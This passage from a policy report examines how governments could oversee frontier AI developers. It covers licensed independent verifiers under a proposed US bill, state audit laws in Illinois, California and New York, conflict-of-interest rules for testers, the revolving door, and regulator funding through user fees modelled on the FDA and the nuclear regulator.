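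The bill's more ambitious proposal is to license "independent verification organizations". The process would work like this:

1. An applicant gives the Commerce Department a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods up to date.
2. The department grants a licence if it finds that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.
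3. A very large developer hires a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months. The department and the developer get the report at the same time, so the developer can't ask for a milder version first.
4. The developer has 14 days to say how it will correct any faults, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether the answer is good enough.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

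The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had assessed turned out not to be safe enough. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good incentive to report problems that their clients would rather not hear about.

The threat of a lawsuit would be much weaker. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model, praises the idea of competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", but under the bill as introduced, that accountability would come almost entirely from the licence.

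The market would also be tiny. If five companies counted as very large (an invented number) and each hired a different verifier, every verifier would depend on one client for all its income from this work. The bill's sections on auditing don't stop a developer from replacing a verifier whose reports it dislikes, although the department could restrict this in its rules on conflicts of interest. It would be safer for the department to assign verifiers, or at least approve any change.

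The pseudonymous newsletter writer amuse warns in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that if only a few firms qualify as verifiers, long waits for an assessment could also hold back new products, as a ban would. The bill does exempt small developers from the licensed assessments. It would also require GAO to report annually on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

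OpenAI supports mandatory independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill that would require them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported third-party auditing. Josh Gottheimer, whose own bill would have the National Security Agency review models, has said that such audits alone are not enough.

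The text may change a good deal. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Her outline of 19 November would also let states keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that she had not yet published a matching bill.

### Audits in the states and at the White House

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making it the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

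The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, so evidence about how well it works won't be available for some time. Cooley (2026), a law firm, describes the law as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. But the auditors will check compliance, so a developer with a weak safety framework might still do well in an audit.

Developers must also send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The agency also handles nuclear safety, so it has some experience with technical oversight. It would still need someone who could notice when a summary left out an important test.

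California has concentrated on the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how outside organisations can assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The version of AB 1405 that CalMatters published in June 2026 gave the state until January 2029 to open the registry. AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* summarises an earlier draft that would have banned conflicts of interest and set up a way to report misconduct. A registry could help the public identify auditors and check for complaints, but it wouldn't show that an auditor could draw out dangerous capabilities from a frontier model.

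The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws because no court could force the six companies that signed it to hire the outside auditors they promised.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

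An embedded evaluator could watch a model being developed and see how the company's staff use it before release. This would avoid the problem AISI had when it first tested a weaker version of Anthropic's Mythos. The evaluator might also find risks from models that a company uses internally and never sells, which an outside tester might not know about.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept teams of its own examiners at the largest banks. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, reviewed the New York Fed's supervision at its request and found that its staff had often been too deferential to the banks, even though the examiners were public employees whom the banks could not pay or dismiss. An AI evaluator who works at a company's invitation has less protection, because the company can withdraw it.

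A government could reduce the danger by paying the evaluators itself, moving them between companies every year or so, and letting them report to an agency without the developer's approval. That would require a law, or at least a contract with penalties for breaking it.

### The experts a government would still need

At a debate on 1 December 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, said his state was considering compulsory audits but wanted to avoid expanding government. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia also worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, wanted lawmakers to decide first what an audit would measure. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center questioned whether federal agencies had the expertise to oversee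 AI.

The FRONTIER Act shows how hard Schruers's problem is. Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefits but might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe (all these figures are invented). If the chance of catastrophe were 1%, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the model would pass. At 12%, it would be $120 billion and the model would fail. Current tests can't reliably distinguish 1% from 12%, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

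The June draft left it to CAISI, working with security agencies and others, to decide what counted as acceptable risk, according to Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece by a member of Fathom. The July bill puts a definition in the law and gives most of the detailed work to a new under secretary for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint. The under secretary's staff would need to be able to do at least four things:

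- judge whether an applicant's proposed tests could find the dangers that matter
- read the verifiers' reports and notice missing evidence
- decide when to order a repeat test, for instance after an accident
- rule on whether a developer had hidden too much of a report from the public.

Emergency orders would require even more expertise. The commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a final one. If the developer challenged the order, the secretary would have to justify it at a hearing, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Officials who had relied entirely on a verifier would have to defend tests they had neither run nor fully understood.

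Borrowing expertise could still save a lot of work. In the earlier CAISI example, testing one model took 36 person-weeks. If three specialists could examine a verifier's report in two weeks, each report would take six person-weeks. Two reports a year from each of five very large developers would take 60 person-weeks, a little more than one full-time job. Licensing, repeat tests and hearings would add to this, but a team of ten or fifteen might manage.

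The government would need to hire that team early, because very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the department licensed the first one with room for a client. If the department lacked staff able to judge license applications, it could delay the whole system indefinitely.

### Rules for people who have worked for developers

Most people who know frontier models well have worked for the companies that make them. Excluding them all would leave a government with few experienced testers, but hiring them without conditions would let some of them evaluate companies they own shares in. Governments mainly use four remedies.

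| Remedy | What it prevents | What it misses | Whom it would probably deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divestment (selling shares) | Profiting from one's own official decisions | Friendships, and hopes of a future job | People with large or fast-growing shareholdings |
| Recusal (staying out of certain cases) | Judging a former employer | Decisions about a rival that help the former employer | Few people, unless nearly every case involves their old employer |
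| A cooling-off period | Favours to a recent or future employer | Promises of a job after the period ends | Many people on short tours of duty |
| Disclosure | Hidden interests | Interests that everybody knows about and nobody acts on | Few people, mostly those who value privacy |

No one seems to have measured how many AI specialists each rule puts off. Ian Hogarth agreed to sell investments when he joined the body that became AISI, which may have cost him an enormous amount. American officials who have to sell shares can often postpone capital gains tax by putting the money into government bonds or diversified funds, but this doesn't replace the growth they give up. Shares in a private company can also be hard to sell quickly.

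Recusal works only if a team has enough people who didn't come from the company being tested. Almost a third of the safety staff in the Glass.ai count worked at Anthropic. If an agency recruited 12 testers in the same proportions, about four would have to recuse themselves from testing Anthropic's models, leaving eight. If ten of the 12 came from Anthropic, only two could do that work.

Recusal also needs to be combined with divestment, because a tester who kept Anthropic shares could stay out of every Anthropic case and still profit from delaying an OpenAI model.

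Cooling-off periods would deprive government of more expertise than any other safeguard against conflicts of interest in tours of duty. If a researcher had to wait two years between leaving a developer and testing models for the government, much of what she knew would be out of date. If she then couldn't work for any developer for two years after leaving government, few people in her position would take the job. A narrower rule would let her return to a developer but bar her from dealing with her old agency for a year or two. The EU has stricter rules for its scientific panel, but the panel's members are part-time advisers, and the same rules would be harder to impose on full-time testers.

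Applying the rules predictably also matters, because a candidate can prepare for a published requirement to sell shares but not for a sudden removal like Collin Burns's from CAISI.

### The revolving door in other industries

Economists have studied what happens when officials move to the industries they oversee. The results are more encouraging than one might expect.

deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend such cases had generally been tougher as regulators. The likeliest explanation is that a lawyer who wants to impress future employers has a good reason to win. There was some evidence of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

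*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, found that more bank regulators left for the industry when enforcement was stricter. That fits the idea that banks pay for people who understand complicated rules, and doesn't fit well with banks mainly rewarding officials for being lenient.

Patent offices provide evidence on the other side. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and that these patents seemed to be of lower quality. Unlike securities lawyers, whose cases end in a public result, patent examiners make many small decisions that outsiders rarely check.

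AI testing is probably closer to patent examination than to securities enforcement, especially when a government keeps its assessments secret. There are also few frontier developers, so a tester can guess who her next employer might be. If governments published summaries and had a second team repeat some of the tests, a reputation for rigour would be more valuable to testers, as it seems to be for securities lawyers.

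### Pooling tests between countries

A small country can also borrow expertise from other governments. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. They have developed tests together and compared their results.

Singapore led one joint exercise that tested two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. People and an AI model then marked the answers. The results came out in 2025.

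The safeguards varied in strength between languages and between types of harm. The AI marker was also less reliable in some languages than in others, so a government that trusted it could have thought a model safer than it was. Small teams could contribute because even a large institute with excellent engineers might lack a native speaker of Telugu.

The exercise used publicly released models, so it did not address the hardest question about sharing, which is whether companies would give unreleased models to several governments. A company that hesitates to give one government an unreleased model will be more reluctant to give it to ten. Members may also keep their best biological and cyber tests to themselves for security reasons.

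Countries with small institutes save money by using existing organisations. Singapore bases its institute at Nanyang Technological University, close to researchers. Japan put its institute inside a public information technology agency, and has published guides that companies can use for their own tests. Canada pays for much of its research through CIFAR and its National Research Council. Australia has joined shared exercises and contributes to Britain's Alignment Project.

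This arrangement leaves small countries dependent on larger ones for information about unreleased models. If AISI or CAISI shared only a short verdict, even two or three specialists in Canberra could ask for the details behind it and check whether the answers made sense.

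## Could fees and special pay scales solve the shortage?

Fees could easily pay for a large testing institute, because the biggest AI developers are rich enough to fund one. New York will start charging large developers for the cost of overseeing them in 2027. Special pay scales would make government jobs acceptable to more researchers, though probably not to most senior staff at frontier developers. Neither fees nor special pay scales would guarantee that a legislature releases the money or that good candidates apply.

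A user fee is a charge on regulated companies that pays for the regulator's work. It differs from the levies discussed earlier, which would pay for independent research.

### How drug companies came to pay for drug review

In the late 1980s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 29 months to decide on a new drug. The agency said it had too few scientists, and estimated that each month's delay cost the manufacturer $10 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2008), drug companies had generally opposed fees because they feared the Treasury would keep the money. They agreed to fees in 1992, after the FDA accepted target review times and Congress promised that fees would add to public funding rather than replace it.

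Accounts differ on whether the FDA had long wanted fees. The Congressional Research Service says the agency had sought them for over 20 years. But Woodcock and Junod's history on the FDA's website describes a 1983 agency study that repeated three decades of doubts about whether fees were wise or feasible.

In fiscal 2027, a company pays $4,600,753 to apply for approval of a drug that needs clinical data, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. After approval, it also pays $416,857 a year for each strength or form of the drug, up to five. The application fee is due on submission, so the FDA collects it whether or not it approves the drug. A small company can get a waiver for its first application, and most drugs for rare diseases are exempt. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress* shows that companies paid no fee for about 43% of applications in fiscal 2025, counting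 half-fee applications as halves.

The law limits the money to drug review and related work. At first, it covered only work done between an application and the FDA's decision. Later renewals added meetings with companies during drug development, and then safety monitoring for as long as the drug was on sale. FDA staff record their hours so that the fees pay only for permitted work.

| Year | Drug staff paid by Congress | Drug staff paid by fees | Total |
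|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 2,390 | 0 | 2,390 |
| 1998 | 1,959 | 470 | 2,429 |
| 2004 | 1,977 | 972 | 2,949 |
| 2007 | 1,772 | 1,143 | 2,915 |

These figures, from the Congressional Research Service, are full-time equivalents. By fiscal 2025 the FDA counted 5,153 staff-years of work on drug review, but that total covers several parts of the agency, so it isn't comparable with the table.

The median approval time for an ordinary drug fell from 26.9 months in 1993 to 12.0 in 1998, and was 13.0 in 2006. For priority drugs, which might be a significant advance on existing treatments, it fell from 20.5 months in 1993 to 6.0 in 2006. The FDA credits the extra staff, but the drug programme had only 39 more people in 1998 than in 1992, an increase of less than 2%. The number of reviewers may have grown faster than the total, since Congress meant most of the fees to pay for reviewers. Even so, the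 deadlines and better-prepared applications probably explain much of the improvement.

### Were faster reviews less safe?

The evidence on safety is mixed. In 2005 the economist Ernst Berndt and three colleagues compared drugs approved before and after the fees began and found no significant difference in the share that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data.

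Both findings could be right. Withdrawals are rare, and a deadline might make a few rushed decisions worse without noticeably changing the overall withdrawal rate. The Congressional Research Service also notes that many things affect drug safety, most of them unrelated to who pays for the review, and that some dangers appear only after a drug goes on sale.

If the deadlines caused the harm, an AI regulator could charge fees without promising to finish its tests by a set date, but developers might be less willing to pay. Drug companies accepted fees because they needed the FDA's permission to sell and wanted it sooner. American AI developers don't need permission, so a faster test is worth much less to them. Speed would matter far more to them under a licensing law, and they would presumably ask for deadlines in return for fees, as the drug companies did.

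### Dependence on the payers

Fees supplied 42% of the FDA's human drug budget in 2007 and more than 65% by 2025, according to Pharmacy Times (2025), which notes that relying on fees creates a conflict of interest. Drug companies cannot withhold their fees over decisions they dislike, and their influence comes mainly from the renewal process. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA discusses its performance goals with the companies. Consumer groups had no guaranteed part in those discussions until 2007. Some FDA staff have reported pressure to meet the resulting deadlines.

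The expiry date makes it hard for the agency to walk away from those talks. BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade body, says that the FDA has prepared layoff notices for thousands of drug reviewers as past expiry dates approached. BIO wants Congress to renew the fees, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* also notes that people often treat the renewal as must-pass legislation. The current authority ends in September 2027.

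An AI testing body would have far fewer payers and would depend more on each one. A permanent fee set by a formula in law would be safer, because developers would have nothing to renegotiate every five years.

### The nuclear regulator's two bills

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power stations, has to recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates, apart from some activities that Congress excludes. It charges by the hour for work on a particular application or licence, and it charges an annual fee that spreads the remaining costs among licence holders.

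Hourly billing would suit AI testing because a new frontier model takes much more work to test than a small update, but it wouldn't raise much money. If testing one model takes 12 people three weeks, as in the earlier CAISI example, the work comes to about 1,440 hours. At an assumed $300 an hour, the developer would owe $432,000 plus the cost of computing. Testing 18 models a year would bring in less than $8 million, so a body with a $100 million budget would have to get most of its money from annual fees.

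Annual fees are also steadier. In fiscal 2024 the FDA's application fees were 25% below its estimate, but its total fee income was almost exactly on target because about 80% of it comes from annual product fees. A testing body funded only by fees on new models could lose half its income in a year when developers released half as many.

Fees also rise for the remaining payers when one leaves, because they have to share the regulator's fixed costs. This happened in the nuclear industry as reactors closed, and a law signed in 2019 capped the annual fee for an operating reactor. With more than 90 reactors, one closure adds about 1% to each of the others' shares. If six AI developers split the costs equally and one merged with another or left the industry, the remaining five would each owe 20% more.

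Hourly bills can be a serious burden for a newcomer with no product to sell. In 2024 Congress lowered the hourly rate for companies applying to build advanced reactors.

### What happened when the SEC left the General Schedule

Congress has let several financial regulators pay more than the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) got this authority in 2002. GAO's *Human Capital Challenges Require Management Attention* (2001) had found that pay was the main reason people left the SEC, though other problems mattered too. The SEC told Congress in April 2002 that it suffered from "extremely high attrition", mainly because its staff earned substantially less than people in the private sector and even at other financial regulators.

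Two years later, GAO surveyed the SEC's lawyers, accountants and examiners again. They were happier with their pay and jobs than in 2001, according to Government Executive's *Job satisfaction increasing at financial regulatory agency* (2004). The SEC had also introduced programmes to improve work-life balance, as GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004) notes, so the survey can't isolate the effect of pay.

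The Block's *Government report* (2022) puts the SEC's attrition rate at 3.8% in fiscal 2020 and 6.4% in fiscal 2022, the highest in ten years. If the rate never exceeded 6.4% in that decade, the SEC had probably recovered from the crisis of 2002. But the job market also changed over those twenty years, so the improvement can't be credited to higher pay alone.

The SEC managed this without matching Wall Street salaries. Its 2002 "pay parity" change meant parity with other financial regulators, and the SEC told Congress that its staff should not expect private-sector pay. This suggests that a government can keep specialists who could earn more elsewhere, if the gap isn't too wide.

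The gap is much wider for AI researchers. Even on the highest federal scales, which pay about $250,000, someone who earns $800,000 at an AI developer would take a 69% pay cut, though the cut would be only 20% for someone who earns $312,000.

Putting AI specialists on those scales would still be good value. Paying 100 of them $250,000 each, instead of the General Schedule's maximum of $197,200, would cost about $6.6 million more a year, assuming benefits and office space add 25% to salaries. Paying them $800,000 each would cost about $75 million more a year than paying them the maximum.

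Unequal pay can cause trouble within government. Part of the SEC's problem before 2002 was that other regulators paid more for similar work. If CAISI alone got a special scale, a NIST physicist with the same qualifications might resent it, or move to CAISI and leave a vacancy behind. H.R. 9363, the bill on CAISI, would limit the damage by exempting no more than 15 technical experts from the normal pay rules. Britain's AISI pays its technical staff an allowance, which also confines the extra money to the jobs that need it. But any such limit will seem unfair to some people who just miss qualifying.

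### Six developers and $100 million

Suppose six developers equally split the cost of a testing body with a budget of $100 million a year, the size Jay Obernolte thought CAISI would eventually need. Each would owe about $16.7 million a year. At its third-quarter 2026 pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $67 billion a year, so its fee would be 0.025% of its revenue, or about two hours' worth.

The next table shows how many specialists the money could employ, again with 25% added to salaries. The last column shows the number if half of the budget goes on computing.

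| Salary | Cost per specialist | Specialists for $100 million | Specialists if half goes on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $197,200 (General Schedule ceiling) | $246,500 | 405 | 202 |
| $250,000 (highest federal scales) | $312,500 | 320 | 160 |
| $800,000 (assumed pay at a developer) | $1 million | 100 | 50 |

These figures are probably too high, because a testing body also needs managers, lawyers and secure buildings. NIST's AI work costs about $600,000 per position in total, which would give about 167 positions. Drug review at the FDA costs $341,000 per staff-year, which would give 293 positions, but drug reviewers don't need clusters of expensive chips.

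Half of the budget would provide $50 million a year for computing. Anthropic alone spends about $780 million a year on safety computing, if the earlier rough estimate for the first half of 2026 is right. With $50 million a year, a testing body couldn't repeat all of a developer's work, but it could run its own long trials on the models that worried it most.

Equal shares would be hard on a smaller developer. A company with $500 million in revenue would pay 3.3% of it, more than 130 times Anthropic's rate. A fee proportional to revenue would avoid this. If the six had a combined revenue of $200 billion (an invented figure), each would pay 0.05% of its own revenue, or $250,000 for the small company and nearly $34 million for Anthropic. But the testing body would then get a third of its income from Anthropic. Public money could cover part of the budget, and a reserve could keep the staff employed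 for a few months if a large payer went bankrupt or challenged its bill in court. The FDA keeps such a reserve, worth about 11.5 weeks of spending at the end of fiscal 2025.

More money still doesn't guarantee that an agency can fill its jobs. By the end of fiscal 2025, the FDA's main drug centre had filled only one of four extra reviewer jobs that its fees allowed for. An AI testing body would recruit from a much smaller group, and a higher budget wouldn't shorten security checks or ease candidates' doubts about whether their jobs would last.

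### New York will send developers a bill

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act charges large frontier developers for its oversight office. The final text, in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the state's Department of Financial Services to charge them "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the law. This includes direct costs, such as the salaries of officials who read safety reports, and indirect costs, such as a share of the department's overheads. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

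Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to pay, which protects most start-ups. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share. The threat of exclusion is strong because few developers could afford to lose their customers in New York City.

The law doesn't specify how much the developers will owe or define "pro rata". The department could divide the cost equally, in proportion to revenue, or by some other measure. If the office cost $3 million a year and six developers registered (both invented figures), equal shares would be $500,000 each. The office can make rules to settle such questions. The state has some experience with this kind of charge. *NY A09008*, an earlier New York State Assembly budget bill, provided for similar payments from virtual-currency companies towards the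 department's costs.

In September 2026 the state appointed the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Existing staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and the state planned to hire more. By late November the registration website was open and the attorney general had announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

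The fees will mainly pay for people to read what developers send. Developers have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and regularly send summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law doesn't require the office to test models itself, so a developer could object to paying for an expensive laboratory. The law also doesn't create a special pay scale.

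A new centre at Binghamton University, a public university in New York, will do some of the technical work by evaluating advanced AI systems and helping the office review the developers' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital. That is a lot for a state project, but the state should publish the donors' names, because an evaluator that relies on gifts from the AI industry would have the same problem as a regulator that relies on fees from that industry.

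### When the legislature keeps control of the money

A regulator funded by fees still depends on its legislature. The FDA can collect and spend drug fees only up to the amounts that Congress sets in its spending laws. The FDA reports that it still holds $78.9 million that it collected above those limits in earlier years and can't spend. Congress has since changed the wording so that the FDA can use any extra money it collects. A fee law for CAISI would need the same wording from the start.

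Legislators may also treat fees as a reason to spend less public money. In 1992 Congress tried to prevent this with conditions known as triggers, which allow the FDA to use the fees only if public spending on the agency, and on drug review in particular, stays above a minimum that rises with inflation. The number of drug staff paid by Congress still fell by about a quarter between 1992 and 2007. Critics say the triggers also left less money for work that the fees didn't cover at the time, such as reviews of generic drugs, because the FDA had to protect its spending on new drugs first.

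A trigger for CAISI would have to be well above its present $10 million. If the minimum were $10 million, Congress could let developers pay for all the growth, and a $110 million centre would get 91% of its money from the companies it tests. A minimum of $50 million would reduce their share to 55%. But if Congress then appropriated only $40 million, CAISI would also lose the right to use its fees, so the law should reduce the fees in proportion to the shortfall instead of cutting them off.
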